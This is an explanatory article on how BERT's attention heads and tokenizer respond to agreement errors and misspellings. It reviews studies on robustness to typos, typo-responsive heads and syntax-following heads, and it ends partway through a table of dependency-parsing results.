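# What BERT's attention heads do with ungrammatical and misspelled text, and what attention maps can show

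## How BERT turns a sentence into attention maps and a verdict

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model from Google, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It converts text into lists of numbers, which a small classifier can use to sort texts, for example into favourable and unfavourable film reviews or grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A Transformer is a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its characteristic part is the attention head, which mixes information between the words of a sentence in proportions it computes for each sentence.

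Those proportions are easy to extract and draw. The base version of BERT has 144 heads, and each head produces one table of proportions, called an attention map, for every sentence. This is partly why so many researchers have studied BERT. By 2020, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 papers about it. Some of this research concerns faulty text. Do particular heads respond to a misspelled word, or to a verb that does not match its subject? If the model classes the sentence as unacceptable, does a picture of the attention weights explain why? The answers depend on what an attention weight is and how much computation lies between the weight and the verdict.

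### One sentence, two ways of spoiling it

Three versions of a sentence will serve as examples throughout:

- Correct: *The keys to the cabinet are on the table.*
- With an agreement error: *The keys to the cabinet is on the table.*
- With a misspelling: *The kesy to the cabinet are on the table.*

The correct version comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), a study of an older type of network. An English present-tense verb must agree in number with the main noun of its subject, here the plural *keys*. But the noun closest to the verb is the singular *cabinet*, so a program that matched the verb to the most recent noun would wrongly pick *is*. Linzen and colleagues call an intervening noun like *cabinet*, whose number is the opposite of the subject's, an agreement attractor. To get the verb right, a model has to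 connect it with *keys*, four words back, and disregard *cabinet*, the word next to it.

The correct sentence and its *is* version form a minimal pair, which is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses 67,000 such pairs, generated from templates, to test whether language models give the acceptable sentence the higher probability. One pair is *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. Because the two sentences are equally long and share almost all their words, length and vocabulary cannot explain much of the difference in a model's response. The same control lets a researcher compare the attention maps for the *are* and *is* versions cell by cell.

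The misspelled version contains a spelling error, *kesy*, but its grammar is intact, and a reader who guesses the intended word recovers the correct sentence. A grammatical error, such as *is* after *keys*, breaks a rule of the language. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) also distinguishes grammaticality from acceptability. It follows the usual convention in linguistics that a formal grammar determines whether a sentence is grammatical, while native speakers' intuitions determine whether it is acceptable.

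The categories overlap. A typing slip can produce an agreement error in which every word is spelled correctly, as when a typist drops the *s* from *keys* and writes *The key to the cabinet are on the table*. *Kim persuaded it to rain* has no misspelling or agreement error, but linguists mark it unacceptable because of its meaning. An experiment on "errors" may therefore be measuring any of several things.

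### From letters to vectors

BERT operates on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. WordPiece produces these tokens in two steps, described in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020). It first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks. Within each word, it then takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning and repeats the search on the rest. Two hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word, so *johanson* may become *johan* and *##son*. Common words like *keys* and *cabinet* stay whole, but the misspelling *kesy* would be split, perhaps into *ke* and *##sy*.

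BERT's software adds the special token [CLS] at the start of the sentence and [SEP] at the end. The correct sentence has nine words, so it becomes eleven tokens, not counting the full stop.

BERT then gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for the segment it belongs to, since BERT can also take two texts at once. The position vector is the network's only source of information about word order. The tokens have not yet exchanged any information, so the vector for *keys* is identical in the *are* sentence and the *is* sentence.

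### What one attention head computes

BERT-base has twelve layers with twelve heads in each. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce the token's query, key and value, which are shorter vectors of 64 numbers each. (The key vector is unrelated to the word *keys* in the example.) The head uses the queries and keys to compute how much information each token takes from every other token, and the values contain that information.

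To find how much token *i* takes from token *j*, the head multiplies the query of *i* and the key of *j* number by number and adds up the products. It divides this sum by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, here 8, to get a score. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

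Here *n* is the number of tokens. The division keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors would make the raw sums so large that the softmax would hardly respond to small changes, which slows learning. Some descriptions of BERT omit this division, including the formula in *What Does BERT Look At?* by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), a much-used study of BERT's heads.

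To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose that the input had only four tokens and that one head gave the token *are* the following scores.

| *are* takes from | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *keys* | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| *cabinet* | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| *are* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| [SEP] | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The third column adds up to 12.11, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 2.7. A token with a score of zero still gets some weight, and the weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to connect in the sentence. Clark and colleagues suspect that putting weight on [SEP] is often a way for the head to do nothing.

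These four weights are part of one row of an attention map. The full map for the correct sentence has eleven rows and eleven columns, and the 144 maps together hold 17,424 weights. The row for *are* shows how much *are* draws from each of the other tokens, while the column shows how much each of them draws from *are*, and the two can differ considerably. A token in BERT can draw from tokens on both sides, so *keys* can draw from the verb that follows it. In the GPT models of the same period, a token could draw only from tokens to its left.

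The head's output for a token is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one entry of the value vector is +1 for *keys*, −1 for *cabinet* and 0 for the other two tokens. The output for *are* in that entry is 0.61 − 0.22, or 0.39, which leans towards the plural. If the entry for *cabinet* were −3, the output would be about −0.06, which leans slightly towards the singular, but the attention map would be the same.

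Because there are so many heads, researchers refer to them by number, usually with the layer first. Clark and colleagues write 8-10 for a head in which the direct objects of verbs put much of their weight on the verb. They seem to count from 1, since the heads they name include no layer 0 or head 0. Their published Python code, *attention analysis*, stores the weights in an array ordered by layer, head and token. Python numbers array positions from 0, so head 8-10 would be at position 7, 9. Other authors take their labels directly from such arrays and count from 0. The mismatch is easy to overlook because all but 23 of the 144 possible names exist under both conventions and refer to different heads. The count starts at 0 if a paper's labels include a 0, and at 1 if they include a 12. If neither appears, readers have to check the paper's text or code before comparing its heads with those of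 another study.

### From the heads to the verdict

Within a layer, the model joins the outputs of the twelve heads into one vector of 768 numbers per token and multiplies it by another learned matrix. It then adds the result to the vector that entered the layer and normalises the sum. The addition, called the residual connection, carries a token's earlier content forward whether or not any head puts weight on it, and attention maps do not show this contribution.

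A small network called the feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and compressing it back to 768. Another residual connection and normalisation follow. The output goes to the next layer, where twelve new heads repeat the procedure with their own matrices.

Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. If the mismatch between *keys* and *is* affects the verdict, some heads must have brought the relevant information together, so they are worth examining. But from the second layer on, the vector at the position of *keys* already contains information from other tokens. A large weight on *keys* in layer 9 is a weight on that mixture, and the label on the edge of the map can mislead because it shows only the original word.

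After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes only the vector at [CLS]. It multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row for each label, and a softmax turns the two results into probabilities for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The matrix has 1,536 entries, compared with about 110 million parameters in BERT-base. The classifier does not receive the attention maps as input. They affect its verdict only through the weighted sums of value vectors they produce and what later layers do with those sums.

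### Training, CoLA and the score

BERT learns its matrices in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, without any grammatical labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the originals from the context. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. For example, *my dog is hairy* could become *my dog is apple*, and the model had to predict *hairy*. These random replacements were the closest pre-training deliberately came to ill-formed text. The model also learned to predict from [CLS] whether one passage followed another in the source, but Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before further training.

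Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of a single task. It adjusts the new classifier and all of BERT's weights together, so the fine-tuned model's attention maps may differ from the original model's. To study what pre-training alone has produced, researchers use a frozen model, whose weights they leave unchanged.

The standard examples for acceptability come from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman compiled. It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, mostly labelled with the original authors' judgements. For example, *They can sing* is labelled acceptable and *many evidence was provided* unacceptable. The training set has 8,551 sentences from 17 of the sources. The other six sources appear only in the development and test sets, to test whether a classifier copes with material unlike its training examples.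 When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted the published label on 13% of them.

About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, and this makes plain accuracy a poor measure. A program that always answers "acceptable" is right 70% of the time and has detected nothing. Researchers therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the verdicts track the labels:

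$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly, *FP* counts the unacceptable ones it accepts, and *FN* counts the acceptable ones it rejects. A perfect classifier scores 1, and verdicts unrelated to the labels score about 0. For the program that accepts every sentence, the fraction is zero over zero, which by convention counts as 0. A hypothetical classifier that accepts 63 of 70 acceptable sentences and rejects 15 of 30 unacceptable ones has an accuracy of 78%, only eight points higher than accepting every sentence, and an MCC of 0.44.

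In *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023) compared a fine-tuned and a frozen BERT-base on CoLA development sentences from the same sources as the training set. The fine-tuned model reached 85.0% accuracy and an MCC of 0.634. The frozen model reached 62.6% accuracy, but its MCC was only 0.039, practically chance level.

Pre-training may still teach BERT grammar, since a frozen model may contain information that a simple classifier on top fails to extract. The high score after fine-tuning doesn't show where the knowledge came from either. The *BLiMP* paper raises this objection to CoLA, because once a model has trained on acceptability labels, nobody can tell whether it learned something from the labels or had already learned it. The CoLA paper offers some evidence that the knowledge was already there. Its classifiers, which predate BERT, needed as few as 300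 examples to learn much of what they ever learned, and Warstadt, Singh and Bowman concluded that training on the labels mainly taught them to use knowledge they already had.

CoLA's compilers left out unacceptable sentences whose only fault was an invented word, such as *This train is arrivable*, and replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in a large British corpus. They also excluded violations of schoolbook rules, like the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, but they kept sentences with mismatched verbs. Fine-tuning on CoLA therefore gives BERT labelled examples of the kind of fault that *is* introduces, but almost none of misspellings, apart from occasional scanning errors in the source texts. If a CoLA-trained classifier rejects the sentence with *kesy*, it is generalizing from other kinds of fault.

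## What a misspelling does to BERT's tokens and attention

A misspelling changes BERT's input before any attention head processes it. The agreement error in *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* replaces one familiar token, *are*, with another, *is*, and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. In *The kesy to the cabinet are on the table*, the tokenizer will probably split *kesy* into fragments, which the heads then have to combine to represent the word. Researchers have measured in some detail how much misspellings harm BERT's predictions, but they know much less about what individual heads do with the fragments.

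### From one word to several fragments

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) lists the tokens that BERT-base produces for several misspelled words. The researchers ran into the problem while building a WhatsApp system to screen job applicants, who made many typing errors on their phones. The last two rows of this table are further examples from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020).

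| Intended word | Typed as | BERT's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *nature* | *natuee* | *nat*, *##ue*, *##e* |
| *rather* | *rathee* | *rat*, *##hee* |
| *driving* | *drivibg* | *dr*, *##ib*, *##g* |
| *and* | *abd* | *abd* |
| *inspire* | *inspird* | *ins*, *##pi*, *##rd* |
| *robustness* | *robustnesss* | *robust*, *##ness*, *##s* |

Because the tokenizer matches from the left, the position of the error matters. The extra *s* at the end of *robustnesss* leaves both of the word's usual tokens intact, but the missing *e* near the end of *inspird* is enough to lose the whole word. *Abd* doesn't break up at all, because it has its own entry in the vocabulary. Only context can reveal that error, as when a typist drops the *s* from *keys*.

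Kumar and colleagues blame the fall in BERT's accuracy on fragments with misleading meanings. *Nat* is a word in its own right, and they argue that no combination of the vectors for *nat*, *##ue* and *##e* will approximate *nature*. Splitting alone can't explain the fall, because BERT also splits correctly spelled words, such as *stardom* into *star* and *##dom*. Clark and colleagues found that about 8% of the words in their data had more than one token. A correctly spelled word always splits in the same way, so BERT can learn during pre-training what its pieces mean together, whereas *nat*, *##ue* and *##e* will rarely have appeared in a row in the pre-training text.

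Fragments also affect the rest of the sentence. If *kesy* becomes two tokens, the input grows from eleven tokens to twelve, and every later token shifts one position and gets a different position vector. The attention map grows from 121 cells to 144, so a researcher can't compare it cell by cell with the map for the correct sentence.

The extra token also changes the attention weights. If a head spreads its weight evenly over the sentence, *keys* gets one eleventh (0.09) in the correct version, while its two fragments together get two twelfths (0.17) in the misspelled version. The word's share nearly doubles even though the head still weights every token equally. Researchers need to rule out this effect before claiming that misspelled words attract attention.

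### How far accuracy falls

Most experiments on BERT and misspellings record only the model's final output, and many use film reviews. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), found that research on the problem between 2017 and 2022 was most active in machine translation and sentiment analysis. A typo doesn't make a review less favourable, so a changed classification is plainly a mistake. Judgments of acceptability are less clear-cut, since a reader could reasonably reject the sentence with *kesy*. The figures below therefore show how badly misspellings disrupt BERT, but give little evidence of how well it would judge the acceptability of such a sentence.

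Kumar and colleagues approximated everyday typing errors by replacing randomly chosen characters with those on neighbouring keys, in both the training and the test data, and fine-tuned BERT-base on the result. On short film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.89 to 0.80 when they changed 5% of the characters, and to 0.70 at 10%. On longer reviews, it fell from 0.93 to 0.79 and then 0.62. These error rates are higher than they sound, because changing 5% of characters at random alters more than a fifth of five-letter words.

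Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured the worst case instead. Their program tried different edits on each review until one changed the model's sentiment classification. It could swap, drop, add or replace letters in words of four letters or more, but it had to leave the first and last letters in place, so it could not have turned *keys* into *kesy*. A single edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%. Human readers still assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 edited reviews that a model had misclassified.

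To find out which words matter most, Sun and colleagues ranked the words in each review by how strongly a small change in the word's vector would affect the classifier's error. They then placed typos in the most influential words, the least influential words, or random words.

| Where the typos go | Accuracy with 1 typo | With 5 typos | With 10 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | 69.0% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
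| Random words | 86.1% | 60.8% | 39.3% |
| Least influential words | 91.7% | 87.2% | 83.9% |

Without typos the model scored 92.9%. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0%.) A classifier that had lost all useful information should still get about half of the reviews right. The score for random words is lower, at 39.3%, probably because the procedure tries several typos for each word and keeps the most damaging one. Only the choice of word was random, so even this row overstates the harm from ordinary typing mistakes.

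Typos did more harm when the task was to answer questions about a passage. One typo in a random word of the question cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%.

Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With up to five typos in each of 100 sentences, the readers noticed an error in about 41 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words and in 19 when they were in the most influential. People noticed misspelled common words, such as *ut's* for *it's*, but these typos did not change BERT's prediction.

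The two studies disagree about added letters. Sun and colleagues found them the least harmful kind of typo, since a word like *applee* may keep most of its tokens. Pruthi and colleagues found them the most harmful, because their program could insert letters that no typist would plausibly add, which gave it many more variants to try. They also found BERT more vulnerable than an older network that treated each word as a unit. That network's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. It turned every word outside its vocabulary into the same "unknown" token, so most misspellings of *beautiful* gave it the same input. WordPiece produces a different token sequence for nearly every misspelling, so an attacker again has more variants to try and needs only one to work.

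The fragments of a misspelled word still keep some information about it. Kumar and colleagues replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that kept words whole and turned misspellings into unknown tokens. On a task that scores the similarity of two sentences, with 10% of characters changed, the correlation with human scores was 0.65 with WordPiece and 0.41 with the whole-word tokenizer. The comparison puts the whole-word tokenizer at somewhat of a disadvantage, because BERT had not trained with it and the correlation was only 0.69 even on clean text.

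Repairing the input works better than retraining the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues placed a separate network in front of BERT that predicts each intended word from its first letter, its last letter, the unordered letters between them and the surrounding words. This raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 75.0% but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points. Training BERT further on misspelled reviews raised accuracy under attack to only 47.0%. *CharBERT* (2020) describes a version of BERT that also receives information about individual characters. On misspelled test sets, the original BERT lost more than 30% of its performance, and the character-aware version lost the least of the models compared.

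### Heads that join fragments

To recover *keys* from the fragments *ke* and *##sy*, BERT has to combine them. A head can do this if the row for *##sy* puts a large weight on *ke*, so that the output at *##sy* contains information from both. In BERT the row for *ke* can also put a large weight on *##sy*, whereas in a left-to-right model only the later fragment can use information from the earlier one. The feed-forward layer can then move the combined vector closer to that of a known word. Other heads can add information from the context, such as the plural verb *are*. BERT's pre-training included some training for this, because the model had to restore words that random tokens had replaced.

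The repair could work this way, but no published study appears to have tested BERT's individual heads on misspelled English. The closest study, *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), examines all 144 heads on grammatical errors such as mismatched verbs. A later section covers Russian acceptability data that also includes spelling errors. Evidence about fragments has to come from other Transformers.

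Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, found heads that join fragments in a model for translating English into German. They had replaced the softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can set weights to exactly zero:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_j = \left[(\alpha-1)z_j - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here *z* is the list of scores, the plus sign means negative values become zero, and τ is whatever number makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, the function approaches the ordinary softmax, and higher values of α concentrate the weight on fewer tokens. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 from the previous section's example, the softmax gave weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With α at 1.5 they become 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0, and with α at 2 the first token has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. The model learned a separate α for each head.

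One head in the first layer learned a value of 1.91. For most words it put nearly all its weight on the current token, but when a word was split into several fragments, it often spread the weight over them. Correia and colleagues scored every head by how much weight it kept among the fragments of a word. The two best heads in the adaptive model scored 88.5% and 89.8%, while no head in the ordinary softmax model scored above 80%.

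BERT uses softmax, so the ordinary model is the better guide to it. A softmax head could still join fragments, but some of its weight would go to the rest of the sentence. The translation data also contained mostly regular but rare words, so a head that joins the usual pieces of a long word may be less useful when the pieces come from a typo.

A small informal experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta, is relevant to that doubt. It used ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. With all its heads working, the model explained the misspelled *comptuer* as a computer. With one fragment-joining head in the first layer switched off, it defined the word as a verb meaning to be part of something, but its handling of correctly spelled text did not noticeably change. The more systematic follow-up tested only words whose first two letters were swapped, with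 hardly any surrounding text. In a full sentence, context might make up for the missing head.

### Where the weight goes when a token is unexpected

A fragment such as *##sy* is also improbable in its position, and improbability may itself affect attention. Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023), in *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, tested this on a frozen BERT-base and four related models. In each of about 20,000 English sentences, they replaced one token with a much less likely one, which lowered BERT's average probability for the token from 0.66 to 0.10. They measured the token's attention weight on itself, averaged over the twelve heads of each layer.

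Overall, they report that an unexpected token draws less on its own information, particularly in the higher layers, but the figures for BERT are more mixed. This table averages those figures over three groups of layers.

| BERT's layers | Weight on itself, original token | Weight on itself, unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Middle seven | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Last three | 0.078 | 0.057 |

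The weight falls in the last three layers and slightly in the first two, but rises in all seven layers between them. The average over the whole network falls only slightly, from 0.061 to 0.060.

Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the model handles an odd token by cancelling its information and spreading attention evenly over the context, but neither claim is well supported. A low attention weight doesn't cancel the token's information, because the residual connection still carries it forward. Their evidence for an even spread is a statistical test that found no difference between the remaining weights before and after the change, which is only weak evidence that there was none. Averaging over twelve heads could also hide one head that reacts strongly. They also tested unlikely words rather than misspellings, so the experiment covers how the model reacts to a surprising fragment but not how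 it joins that fragment to its neighbours.

Their measure concerns the odd token's row of the attention map. Its column shows how much the other tokens draw from it, and newer evidence on this comes from larger models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, gave misspelled questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the share of all attention weight that fell on the corrupted tokens. When they swapped letters in 30% of the words, the share ranged from 0.17 in Llama 3.1 to 0.53 in Qwen 3.5. They report that corrupted tokens often get more weight than expected from their number.

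If the typos covered the whole prompt, though, with three words in ten misspelled, evenly spread attention would already give the corrupted tokens a share of roughly 0.3 or more. Only Qwen is clearly above that. In one figure in *E-Bench* (2024), Llama 2's attention weight on *moon* instead drops when the user types *mon*. The figure comes from cases where changing the prompt had made the answer worse, so it may not be typical.

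### Correcting the weights

If misplaced attention caused the errors, restoring the correct attention should fix them. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematical word problems for each model, with one word in ten misspelled. They ran the model on the clean text, saved its attention scores and inserted them while the model processed the misspelled text. In a second test they left attention unchanged and restored the vectors of the correct tokens, and in a third they restored both. The last three columns give the share of the lost accuracy recovered in each test. A negative figure means the model did worse than it did on the misspelled text with nothing restored.

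| Model | Accuracy lost to typos | Clean attention | Clean tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 points | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 points | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14 points | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring clean attention alone made things worse in every model, although the effect in Mistral could be due to chance. The model then attends to the right places but collects the wrong content from them. Restoring the tokens alone gave a clear improvement only in Llama. Restoring both helped every model except Qwen, whose small initial loss makes its percentages unreliable. Reducing the weight on unusual tokens also hurt, by as much as 31 points, which suggests that the models were getting something useful from the fragments.

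In problems padded with an irrelevant sentence, Zhu and colleagues also misspelled words either in that sentence or in the part needed for the answer. Attention moved towards the misspelled words in both cases. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points, which could be chance, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. A bright column over a misspelled word in an attention map is therefore poor evidence that the word caused the model to make an error.

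*AxBERT* (Wang, Zhu and Xie, 2025) describes a Chinese spelling corrector that compares BERT's attention with statistics on which characters tend to occur near each other, and lowers the weight on characters that don't fit. Wang and colleagues report high precision on standard tests. Their method differs from Zhu and colleagues' experiment in two ways that could explain the apparently better results. The model trains with the adjustment in place, so it can adapt, and it works on single characters, so a wrong character remains one token instead of splitting into several. Wang and colleagues pool the attention heads, so their method can't single out a head that detects misspellings.

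*LEA* (Almagro, Almazán and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a term to the attention scores that reflects how similarly two words are spelled. Ordinary attention scores depend on the tokens' vectors, and *nature* shares no token with *nat*, *##ue*, *##e*, even though *nature* and *natuee* agree in five of six letters. The added term makes models that receive two sentences together and judge their similarity more robust to typos. This gain suggests that BERT's heads recover the similarity in spelling incompletely at best, because the term would add little if they already recovered it from the fragments.

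The method works only if the other sentence contains the correctly spelled word. A single sentence such as *The kesy to the cabinet are on the table* has no correct *keys* to match, so a classifier that judges single sentences would probably benefit less.

### Typo heads in newer models

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct search for heads that respond to misspellings. It covers ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It does not include BERT, and unlike BERT, all ten models process text only from left to right.

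The task was to name a word from its definition, for example *cygnet* from *a young swan*. For each model, Tsuji and colleagues kept the definitions it answered correctly and most confidently, 5,000 for most models and 1,000 for the Llama family, so each model's accuracy on its clean dataset is 100%. For the typo dataset, they inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words of the definition, so *young* might become *youneg*.

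Comparing these two datasets would mix up two effects. *Young* is one token and *youneg* is two, *you* and *neg*, so a head might react to the spelling or only to the word being split. The third dataset, called the split dataset, separates these effects by keeping the correct spelling but forcing the tokenizer to cut the word into as many pieces as the typo produced, for instance *y* and *oung*. If a head responds to *you*, *neg* but not to *y*, *oung*, it is responding to more than the split.

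To compare heads, Tsuji and colleagues measured how concentrated their weights were. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one distribution is from another, and compared each row of an attention map with a perfectly even spread. Dividing by the largest possible value puts rows of different lengths on the same scale:

$$\frac{D_{KL}(P \,\|\, U_m)}{\log_2 m} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log_2 p_j}{\log_2 m}$$

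*P* is the row of weights, *m* is the number of tokens it covers and *U* is the even spread. The result is 0 if all tokens get the same weight and 1 if a single token gets everything. The four weights 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 score about 0.24. Adding up the rows and averaging over all inputs gives a score *s* for each head on each dataset, and the head's response to typos is

$$\Delta_h = s_h^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_h^{\text{clean}}, s_h^{\text{split}}\right)$$

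A positive value means that the head concentrates its weight more when the text is misspelled than with either kind of correct text, while a negative value is supposed to mean that it spreads its weight more widely. In every model, the largest negative values were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these heads, which they call typo heads, repair misspellings by drawing on a wide context rather than focusing on particular tokens.

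The formula favours that conclusion to some extent. It subtracts the higher of two scores, so random variation will tend to produce a slightly negative value even for a head that typos don't affect. A negative value also doesn't guarantee that attention is more spread out than on clean text. For example, a head that scored 0.30 on clean text, 0.50 on split text and 0.40 on typos would have a Δ of −0.10, yet its attention would be more concentrated when the text was misspelled than when it was clean. A head that joins fragments might behave like this if it worked well on *y*, *oung* and less well on *you*, *neg*.

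Tsuji and colleagues then switched off the 1.5% of heads with the strongest response in either direction, and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. That 1.5% was three heads in the smallest Gemma model and 22 in the largest.

| Model | Input | Accuracy with all heads | Without random heads | Without typo heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Typos | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
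| | Clean text | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Typos | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Clean text | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Typos | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Clean text | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Removing the typo heads did more damage than removing random heads in the 2B model, but less in the two larger models. Tsuji and colleagues infer that smaller models depend more on typo heads, but they ran each experiment only once, and with so few heads the result depends heavily on which ones are randomly chosen. Results from the other model families are inconclusive. In Qwen 2.5 3B, removing the typo heads cut accuracy on misspelled text from 0.92 to 0.41, while removing random heads cut it to 0.88. In Llama 3.2 1B, either kind of removal left the model almost unable to do the task.

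Even the result for Gemma 2 2B is hard to interpret as the loss of a repair mechanism. Without its typo heads, the model lost 19 points on clean text and only 11 on misspelled text. If those heads specialized in repairing typos, the loss should be larger on misspelled text. Tsuji and colleagues accept that the heads probably serve general purposes as well.

They also acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a head that repairs typos from one that typos disrupt. Their example is Gemma 2 9B processing the definition *not refined or processed*, with the last word misspelled as *pbrocessed*. One high-scoring typo head normally responds to sentence boundaries, and the misspelling disrupts it. Another connects words with related meanings, which could help the model work out the intended word. Most of the typo heads also put a large weight on the special token at the start of the input, which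 fits poorly with the idea that they gather information from the whole context.

Tsuji and colleagues got a clearer result from the feed-forward layers. They applied a similar method to the layers' individual units, called neurons, and switched off the 0.5% that responded most to typos. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on misspelled text fell from 0.86 to 0.73, while switching off random neurons left it at 0.87. Accuracy on clean text also fell, to 0.84, when the typo-responsive neurons were off. If much of the repair takes place in the feed-forward layers, attention maps won't show it, because those layers have no attention weights.

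## Heads that follow syntax and agreement in well-formed sentences

Researchers have looked for attention heads that connect verbs with their subjects in correct sentences to find out how BERT handles agreement. Much of this research examines BERT itself, head by head, unlike the work on misspellings. Researchers found heads that follow some grammatical relations closely, but the subject-verb relation is not among those they follow best.

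### Scoring a head as a parser

Linguists often describe sentence structure as a set of dependencies, which are links between pairs of words. In each link, a dependent attaches to its governor. (Linguists usually call the governor a "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the first *the* depends on *keys* as its determiner, and *keys* depends on *are* as its subject. A parser is a program that finds such links, and a treebank is a collection of sentences with the links marked.

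Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a parser that needs no training. They ran BERT on a treebank of *Wall Street Journal* articles and scored each head in four steps:

1. Merge fragments into words. If a word has several tokens, add up their columns in the attention map and average their rows. Each row still sums to 1.
2. Find the head's guess. In a word's row, this is the other word with the largest weight, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP].
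3. Compare the guess with the treebank. The guess is correct if it is the word's governor. Clark and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from governor to dependent.
4. Compare the head's accuracy with a fixed-offset baseline, a rule that always picks the word at a certain distance, such as the next word to the right. They used whichever distance worked best for the relation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head produces this row for *keys*:

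| [CLS] | *The* | *keys* | *to* | *the* | *cabinet* | *are* | *on* | *the* | *table* | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The largest weight on another word is 0.22, on *are*, so the head is correct for this subject. The best fixed offset for subjects is one word to the right, which gives *to*, the wrong word. The score doesn't depend on the margin, so the head would still be counted as correct if *are* had 0.15, just ahead of *cabinet*, but not if it had 0.13.

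Merging would also make the misspelled sentence's map the same size as the correct sentence's, but the column for *kesy* would keep the extra weight from its two tokens.

### What single heads follow

This table gives the best head for several relations in Clark and colleagues' results.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-offset baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | *the cabinet* | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
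| Direct object and verb | *lost the keys* | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | *to the cabinet* | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and noun | *small keys* | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
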